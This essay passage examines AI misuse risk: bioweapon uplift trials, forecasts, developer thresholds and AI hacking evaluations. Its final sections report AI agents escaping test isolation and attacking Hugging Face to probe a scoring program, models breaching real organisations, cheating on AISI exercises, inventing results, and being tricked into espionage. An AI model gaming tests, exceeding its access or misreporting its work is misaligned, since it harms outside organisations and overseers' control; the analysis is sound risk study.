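Both measures depend on what "without AI" means. An attacker without a chatbot can still use a search engine and a library. One developer's safety framework, reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore counts only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research and tools. The framework proposes controlled trials that compare a group with access to the model and a group without. It treats "material uplift" as the danger threshold but, according to the review, never defines how much uplift is material.

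The invented example also assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models risk using four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage from each attack. The paper tentatively finds that current AI increases total risk in seven of its nine scenarios, and that all four factors contribute. In the invented example, if AI also encouraged another 500 people to try, there would be 1,500 attackers with a 0.2% chance each, and the expected number of successful attacks would rise from two to three.

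A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to estimate such changes. Researchers first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how evidence about AI, such as its scores on standard tests, should change each factor, and combine the answers in a simulation. The simulation produces a range of possible risks, reflecting the experts' uncertainty.

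### Whether this is human risk instead

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say it describes human risk, not AI risk, because a person chose to do the harm. Zador and LeCun end their article by saying that if the worst happens, "we will have only ourselves to blame". WVU ENews' *AI doesn't threaten humanity, its owners do* (2024) quotes Joseph Jones, who fears an AI takeover less than the fact that "our humanity hasn't kept up with our technology".

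Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this line of thought into what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailties they mean ordinary human limitations, such as poor reasoning, recklessness and selfishness, including those of groups and organisations. These can affect how people design AI, how they use it and how they regulate it. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

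1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. People have reason to reduce these frailties anyway, apart from any existential risk.
5. If people can reduce the risk this way and have reason to do so anyway, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
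6. Therefore there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues think the fifth step lacks support. Society can work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time, and anyone who thinks this would take too many resources has to show it. Society may also need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

They also question the first step. Researchers working independently might each act sensibly and still produce results that become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender could reply that combining them carelessly is itself a human failing. But if every harm from technology counts as human frailty once we trace it back far enough, the first step is true by definition and doesn't help us decide what to do.

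Their other two criticisms concern the room for error. With most technologies people can learn from a disaster, but if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, there may be only one chance to get it right. People may also be unable to overcome their frailties well enough to do so. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

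Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI. The argument they examine is about research into takeover and gives no reason to neglect misuse. Someone who found it convincing would have reason to spend more on preventing misuse, since malice and recklessness are among the failings it covers.

The slogan "human risk, not AI risk" is a stronger claim, and a misleading one, as the invented example shows. One attack a year would have happened without AI. The other needed both a person intent on harm and a system that helped, so removing either would have prevented it. It is fair to blame the attacker, but the AI's contribution still matters. Blame also suggests policies aimed at the attacker, such as punishing offenders or restricting their access to the technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that this focus can miss how the technology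 changes people's incentives and circumstances.

### The intermediary's own limits

The second reply is harder to dismiss. The person has a body, but their physical abilities and skills are limited too. A novice with perfect instructions may have clumsy hands, too little money or no patience for months of failed attempts. Other people may notice and call the police. AI may remove one obstacle and leave the rest in place. This objection passes the test because the harm needs a person who can carry it out.

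The objection's force depends on how large the remaining obstacles are. If the police in the invented example stop half of the would-be attackers, whether or not they use AI, the expected number of attacks a year falls from one to a half without AI, and from two to one with it. AI then adds half an attack a year instead of a whole one, but it still doubles the total. An obstacle that AI does not affect reduces the extra harm in proportion to the share of attackers it stops, so it removes that harm completely only if it stops all of them.

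In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses a model of this kind to estimate the risk that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would spread into an epidemic. He then considers hypothetical future AI that would coach people in both laboratory work and planning. One condition is that the AI would enable an additional 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza.

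Righetti estimates that, with such AI and no new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic from this kind of attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. He assumes that AI would increase the share of people who could make a virus and, among those without a doctorate in laboratory biology, the share who would try. He leaves the other obstacles unchanged. A third to two-thirds of capable attackers, depending on their training, would still be caught or otherwise stopped, and only about one attack in five would cause an epidemic.

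These figures rest heavily on Righetti's judgement, and his 90% ranges are wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. Righetti assumes the improvement in laboratory skill, so the model cannot show whether AI would give novices that skill.

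## Help for human attackers with biological and chemical weapons

Righetti had to assume that AI could improve novices' laboratory skill, and sceptics have good reason to question this. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes delicate physical work, whereas fraud and hacking happen mostly at a keyboard. AI's lack of a body therefore seems more likely to matter here than for any other harm that people might use AI to commit.

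### Skill that is hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summing it up as "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance without being able to explain how. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

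In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera applies the idea to bioweapons. Scientists published instructions for most of the relevant techniques long ago, so finding them isn't the hard part. Even moving a small amount of liquid between containers depends on speed, angle, temperature and humidity, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Biologists learn such skills by failing repeatedly beside someone more experienced, much as surgeons and plumbers do. Olvera concludes that AI would change the danger a great deal if information were the main obstacle, but much less if physical skill is.

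The history of weapons programmes gives this view some support. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even large state programmes struggled because their scientists could not easily pass on practical know-how. Teams who had worked together for years held this know-how, and secrecy and poor management kept them from sharing it.

Sceptics also cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with science graduates, its own laboratories and a lot of money. Its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured many more. The cult could have killed far more people with a purer product and a better way of spreading it.

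However, the cult may have lacked knowledge as well as practical skill. Later analysis suggested that in at least one of its biological attacks, it released a strain that could not cause serious disease. If it chose that strain out of ignorance, a good adviser could have caught the mistake.

Tacit knowledge is also a different obstacle from the one that embodiment objections describe. If an experienced virologist coached a novice by text message, the novice would still have to learn to work with a steady hand, even though the virologist has a body and decades of practice. Giving the adviser a body would not remove this obstacle, because it is the user who lacks the skill. Bodily experience might make the advice better, because the virologist remembers what usually goes wrong. But researchers have to measure whether an LLM's advice is good enough to get a novice through the work.

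### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices in biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and LLMs. The second group could use any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

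The participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions five days a week. They attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to request. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

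Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The LLM group did somewhat better on other measures. In the first core task, growing human cells and keeping them alive, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, and those with LLMs finished about six days sooner. The gap in success rates just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, it was a little larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the LLM group completed the step. LLMs seem to have helped people get started and get further, but not to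 have helped more of them finish.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like or how to hold a tool. Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that an LLM would have helped. The participants who used LLMs most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

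### What the result can and cannot exclude

With only nine successes in total, the trial provides little evidence about small or moderate effects. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, choosing the number of participants on the expectation that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

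The trial is, however, good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists. If LLMs had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 people in the LLM group should have finished, but only four did.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that LLMs help at all is about 85%. They ran this analysis after the main result turned out to be uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. It also covers single tasks, not a whole attack.

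Even so, an effect of this size would not be negligible. If a factor of 1.4 did carry over to whole attacks, and one successful attack a year were expected without AI, AI would add about two more every five years.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a working laboratory with the right materials in stock, whereas an attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. The participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, while a determined attacker might spend years. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

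More than half of the people without LLMs grew the cells, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. This is awkward for the sceptic, because tacit knowledge was evidently not much of a barrier to this task, even for beginners with a search engine.

### Clumsy hands or wrong advice

A low success rate could mean that the novices lacked manual skill or that the models misled them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate these explanations by reviewing the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND.

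They concentrated on one core task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied stock before starting the hands-on part. The choice required no manual skill, since people could make it entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most of them therefore seemed to have failed at the hands-on part.

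But many of the 56 had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable procedure. That left only 29 people with any chance of succeeding at the hands-on work, and 12 of them (41%) did. Assuming that all 56 started with the right materials would put the success rate at 21%.

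Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful or capable than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. Still, many of the failures began with mistakes made on a computer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

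This is partly what the understanding objection predicts, since the models gave bad advice about an unfamiliar problem. But the problem was comparing long strings of letters, and it is hard to see how a body would have helped. Such a weakness can also disappear as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

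Tests that involve no laboratory work already show much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The review also cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. By May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

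Novices who took the same test with an LLM's help scored only 28%, which was better than the experts but far below what the models scored on their own. Hong and colleagues suggest the gap arose because beginners often don't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. If so, practice or a better interface could close some of the gap.

AI did less well in a recent test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which gave five frontier models the records of real laboratory projects up to a certain point and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 40% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The scores are rough, because there were only 20 tasks with one attempt at each, and a model could lose marks for suggesting a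 sensible step that the laboratory did not take. But the result does suggest that models are still weak at judging what to try next, a skill that experts find hard to put into words.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best direct evidence on whether AI helps with hands-on work concerns systems more than a year old. The evidence about current systems comes from tests done on a computer.

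### Novices, trained attackers and the developers' thresholds

AI developers can't wait for such a trial before they release a model, so they set thresholds in advance and decide whether each model crosses them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. According to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

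In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. It also gave Mythos 5.1 the same classification, "with some uncertainty".

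OpenAI had taken a similar step in July 2025, the same summer that Hong and colleagues' novices were at work. It rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, a rating for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

The ratings and the trial conflict less than they seem to. A developer applies a precautionary rating when it can no longer rule out serious help, and the trial could not rule out a doubling. Anthropic's 2026 ratings also concern newer models than the ones in the trial. But the ratings are weaker evidence than a measurement, because each company judges its own product, largely from written tests and expert opinion. A CB-1 rating is a reason for safeguards, but it doesn't show that any novice has succeeded with the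 model's help.

The distinction between the two thresholds matters for the embodiment sceptic because the argument from tacit knowledge applies mainly to novices. A trained biologist already has the practical skills but may lack knowledge from a neighbouring speciality, or time to read the literature, and an LLM can make up for both with text. Wrong answers were one of the things that held the novices back, and trained users are better at noticing them. AI could therefore help experts considerably while doing little for beginners, and a trial of beginners would not detect the help to experts.

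However, there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and hardly any of the biologists want to kill people. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in Transformer, notes that people with the motive rarely have the expertise and resources. David Manheim, a researcher interviewed for the article, says that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also in the article, worries that AI will close this gap by giving expertise to malicious but otherwise average people. The trial is evidence that AI had not narrowed the gap much as of 2025. It doesn't address his other worry, that people who are already experts could do more damage than before.

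Most of the published trials concern biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory studies, all on biological tasks, some with as few as eight or ten participants. The sceptic's case is stronger for chemical weapons. An epidemic could in principle grow from a small release, but a poison does not spread from one person to the next, so an attacker who wants to kill very large numbers has to make and disperse a great deal of it, and advice does less to reduce that physical work.

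### Laboratories that supply the hands

An attacker who lacks practical skill might try to have someone else, or a machine, do the work. At contract laboratories, trained staff run experiments for paying customers. Automated "cloud" laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet for robots to follow. Either could provide the manual skill that both the novice and the AI lack.

Software can already direct such machines to some extent. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on biological tasks that they carry out with software tools, and the best models match or exceed human experts. It also reports one real-world check, in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that then completed a standard piece of genetic engineering.

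In a larger project involving OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments over six months, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston ran them (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). The project aimed to make a harmless protein more cheaply, and it cut the cost to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best.

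People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz that humans chose the problem, set the limits and decided where to use GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in a round when the team gave the model internet access and data analysis tools, but staff also improved some of the biological ingredients in that round, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the AI. The model was also refining a process that already worked, in a laboratory whose owners wanted it to succeed. An attacker would have to build a laboratory or get an existing one to carry out a dangerous project without its staff realising.

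Automation therefore weakens the skill barrier but may strengthen another, the risk of being caught. Someone working alone in a garage has no colleagues to become suspicious, whereas staff or software at a commercial laboratory can check customers' orders, as some companies that make DNA to order already do. In terms of Righetti's model, automated laboratories could increase both the share of people able to make a virus and the share who get caught. Which effect is larger depends on how carefully laboratories check their customers. If they don't check at all, the sceptic's best argument becomes much weaker as automation spreads.

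### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasters have tried to estimate how this affects the chance of a disaster. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the 2025 trial's results came out. Most overestimated how well novices would do, and greatly overestimated how much LLMs would help them.

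| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from the result, even though they know the work best. People who have practised a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The comparison is shaky because it includes only 17 virologists, but it is a reason for caution about expert judgements of what novices can do, including those behind the developers' ratings.

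Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before respondents saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it.

They then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk, as one would expect if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. Their median forecast for an actual repeat was that just 7% of the LLM group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

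*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and raised this to 1.5% assuming LLMs had gained several new abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which the latest models appear to do. The 1.5% is not the current estimate, because it also assumed other abilities and the experts gave it without knowing how the novices would perform.

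All these numbers are judgements about an event with almost no precedent, and respondents disagreed widely. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. But small probabilities matter when the harm is this large. Righetti calculates that the increase in risk he models would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, even though most years would have no such attack.

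## Computer networks as a place where software acts directly

The novices in the Boston trial had to handle the cells themselves, because a language model could only tell them what to do. Breaking into a company's computers requires no manual work. The intruder sends commands to other machines and reads what comes back, and a program can do both. Cyberattack is therefore the clearest case in which AI might cause serious harm without a human intermediary. The dispute over whether sending commands counts as acting in the world predates LLMs and began with an argument about robots.

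### Brooks's robots and Etzioni's softbots

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks turned against AI programs that solved abstract puzzles. These programs solved one problem after another, in a world where nothing unexpected happened and nothing carried over between problems. They usually had perfect information about that world. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) set two requirements that such programs did not meet. Situatedness means a system responds to "the here and now of the world" rather than to an abstract description of it. Embodiment, for Brooks, adds a body whose actions immediately affect what the system senses.

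Brooks gave two reasons for insisting on a physical robot. First, a researcher using a simulation can easily persuade himself that the simulated camera is realistic and that small errors of movement won't matter, but testing a robot in a busy corridor soon exposes these mistakes. Second, Brooks thought only physical contact with the world could solve the symbol grounding problem.

Brooks found an early version of the choice in a 1948 essay by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing considered giving a machine cameras, microphones and a way to move, but he judged this a tremendous undertaking. He recommended games and codebreaking instead, because they "require little contact with the outside world". Brooks has since returned to the essay and considers it more profound than Turing's better-known work, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Codebreaking is an odd example of detachment from the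 world, though, since Turing's own wartime work on German naval codes helped the Allies decide where to send their convoys.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (1993) accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that this required a robot. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, since people do real work in it and nobody has to simulate it. Experiments there are also cheaper, and researchers avoid the problems of noisy cameras and slipping wheels.

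In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) describe Rodney, a software robot, or "softbot", that they built on this principle. Rodney worked in UNIX, an operating system that users control by typing commands. Commands that changed something, such as compressing a file, served as its limbs, and commands that reported something, such as which files a folder contained, served as its senses. Rodney could never have complete information about the system, and the information it had went out of date as people logged in, renamed files and connected new machines, so it had to keep gathering more while it planned. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) extended the idea to email, file transfer and the search tools of the time.

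The softbot Rodney worked in a world with the surprises and ongoing history that Brooks found lacking in older programs. Rodney had no body, and a softbot that reads the word "coconut" in a file is no closer to coconuts than Bender and Koller's octopus is. The word "file" is different because the softbot can open a file, change it and see the result. A system may lack grounding for most of what people talk about and still have plenty of grounding for the things an intruder works with.

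### Whether a software agent is situated

Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, define an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. A system is situated if it receives sensory input from its environment and can act to change that environment. Their examples of environments include the physical world and the internet. Their example of disembodied intelligence is MYCIN, a medical advice program from the 1970s. MYCIN's only contact with the patient was through a user, who typed in the facts of the case and read the advice.

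A chatbot that only answers questions is in the same position as MYCIN. The same model with a command line and a network connection meets the definition of situatedness, because it can send a command, read the reply and use it to choose the next command. How autonomous it is depends on how long people leave it to work alone.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, require an autonomous agent to pursue its own agenda. This definition seems harder to meet, because an agenda sounds like the drives that sceptics say AI lacks. But Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, counts a thermostat as an agent whose single drive is to keep the temperature within a range, and says that designers can simply build drives in. He calls software of this kind embodied "in the situated sense". Heylighen would reply that nothing matters to a thermostat, which may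 well be true, but a built-in goal is enough to keep a program working towards a target.

The physical-reach objection is weaker on computer networks, because people have already built and connected the machines for other purposes. An intruder can take control of those machines without being given it, and can then steal secrets or wipe a hospital's records without needing hands.

The understanding objection becomes a matter of measured skill, since a program either gets in or fails, and researchers can count how often.

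### Thirty-two steps through a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skill of AI models since 2023. In its simpler exercises, a model must find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in a target system. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

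A real attack combines many such steps, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do everything else without help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

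AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If they were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear in more than a third of such comparisons.

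Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in a long attack. An agent that fails at 4% of steps and can never retry will complete all 32 steps about 27% of the time (0.96 to the power of 32). If it fails at only 2% of steps, it will finish about 52% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because AISI's models can retry and some steps are much harder than others. But it shows how an attack that usually fails could start to succeed more often than not without any dramatic change in the model.

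More computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on these simulations, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model.

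To estimate the trend, AISI uses a different set of tasks, each testing a narrower skill. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

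AISI can't say whether those two models mark a faster trend or a single jump. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and many of the human times are estimates. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes the results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that there was an unexpected jump and says recent models follow a long-standing trend. Even if that is right, models' limits in one year don't reliably predict their limits in the next.

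Brooks's complaint about simulations applies here too. AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and little of the protective software that companies commonly use, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. Success in them therefore doesn't show that a model can avoid detection. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has noted that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

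Tests with some defences support the caution. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), AI systems exploited real flaws in websites and moved through company-like networks. But their results varied widely between attempts, they struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in, and they left warning signs when defences were active. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security company Irregular found that this more recent model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was also barely better than its predecessor at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%.

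The understanding objection therefore fails as a general claim about networks, since a system without a body can carry out a long plan in a network it has never encountered. The objection can still be made about networks with human defenders, because models do worse when someone has prepared for them, and defenders create the kind of unfamiliar situation in which sceptics expect AI to fail.

### Break-ins at real organisations

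Some AI-run attacks have got past the defenders of real organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that attackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases and took data. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. After detecting it in September, the company closed the attackers' accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

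Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the operational work, and that people stepped in for only a few decisions in each attack. The people chose the targets, so the motive was human. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that they deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing. A system with no goal of harming anyone, and some training against doing so, still did most of the work because it was misled about its situation.

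Claude also made mistakes that fit the understanding objection. It exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and some outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for them to verify its account.

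The next case was a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. No person chose the target. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had been taking part in a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

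METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks. The US Senate opened an inquiry.

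On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Malicious code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

### Harm without a drive

Etzioni, Lesh and Segal had described a harmless version of this problem more than 30 years earlier. Suppose a user asks a softbot to find a file called "core-dump". The softbot might rename the user's research paper "core-dump", because that satisfies the request. If the user then deletes "core-dump", the paper is gone. Etzioni and colleagues dealt with this by adding a type of goal that the softbot should meet by looking for something without changing it. They also let users forbid it to alter particular things.

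The Hugging Face attack has the same structure on a far larger scale. The agents had a scored task, and they sought information about the score by a route no one had approved. In a separate study, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested tried to get round the rules of its hacking exercises, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some of what they did was explicitly prohibited.

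A defender of the drive objection can accept all of this. Heylighen already treats reward hacking as a real problem, and nothing in METR's finding suggests that the agents wanted to survive or to rule anyone. People had also assigned the agents to hack, so only the choice of target was new. And investigators have to infer an agent's purpose from what it did and wrote, which may not reveal what produced the behaviour.

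But the objection is meant to reassure people that AI won't attack them unless someone wants it to. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked. The agents needed only an assigned task, a way to reach outside systems, and training that had not taught them firmly enough to stay within the limits. This supports the common reply that a goal can take the place of a drive. It is much weaker evidence that such a goal would lead a system to seize power, since the agents were seeking information about one test.

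### From data to machinery

These intruders reached only data. But computers also control pumps, furnaces and power lines, and software that takes over a controller can move heavy objects. An AI agent inside such a system would have something like a body, because it could read gauges and turn valves.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It had reached the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and made some of them spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) judged in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially admitted it. In a 2007 test, engineers at the US government's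 Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only digital commands.

Stuxnet still depended on people with bodies. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the program in, perhaps without knowing it. In 2011 the New York Times reported that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges like Iran's. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that powerful states were better able than weak attackers to carry out an operation that needed this much intelligence gathering and engineering. His argument is similar to the one from tacit knowledge, because breaking a particular machine takes knowledge of how that machine behaves as well as the computer skills to get into the network.

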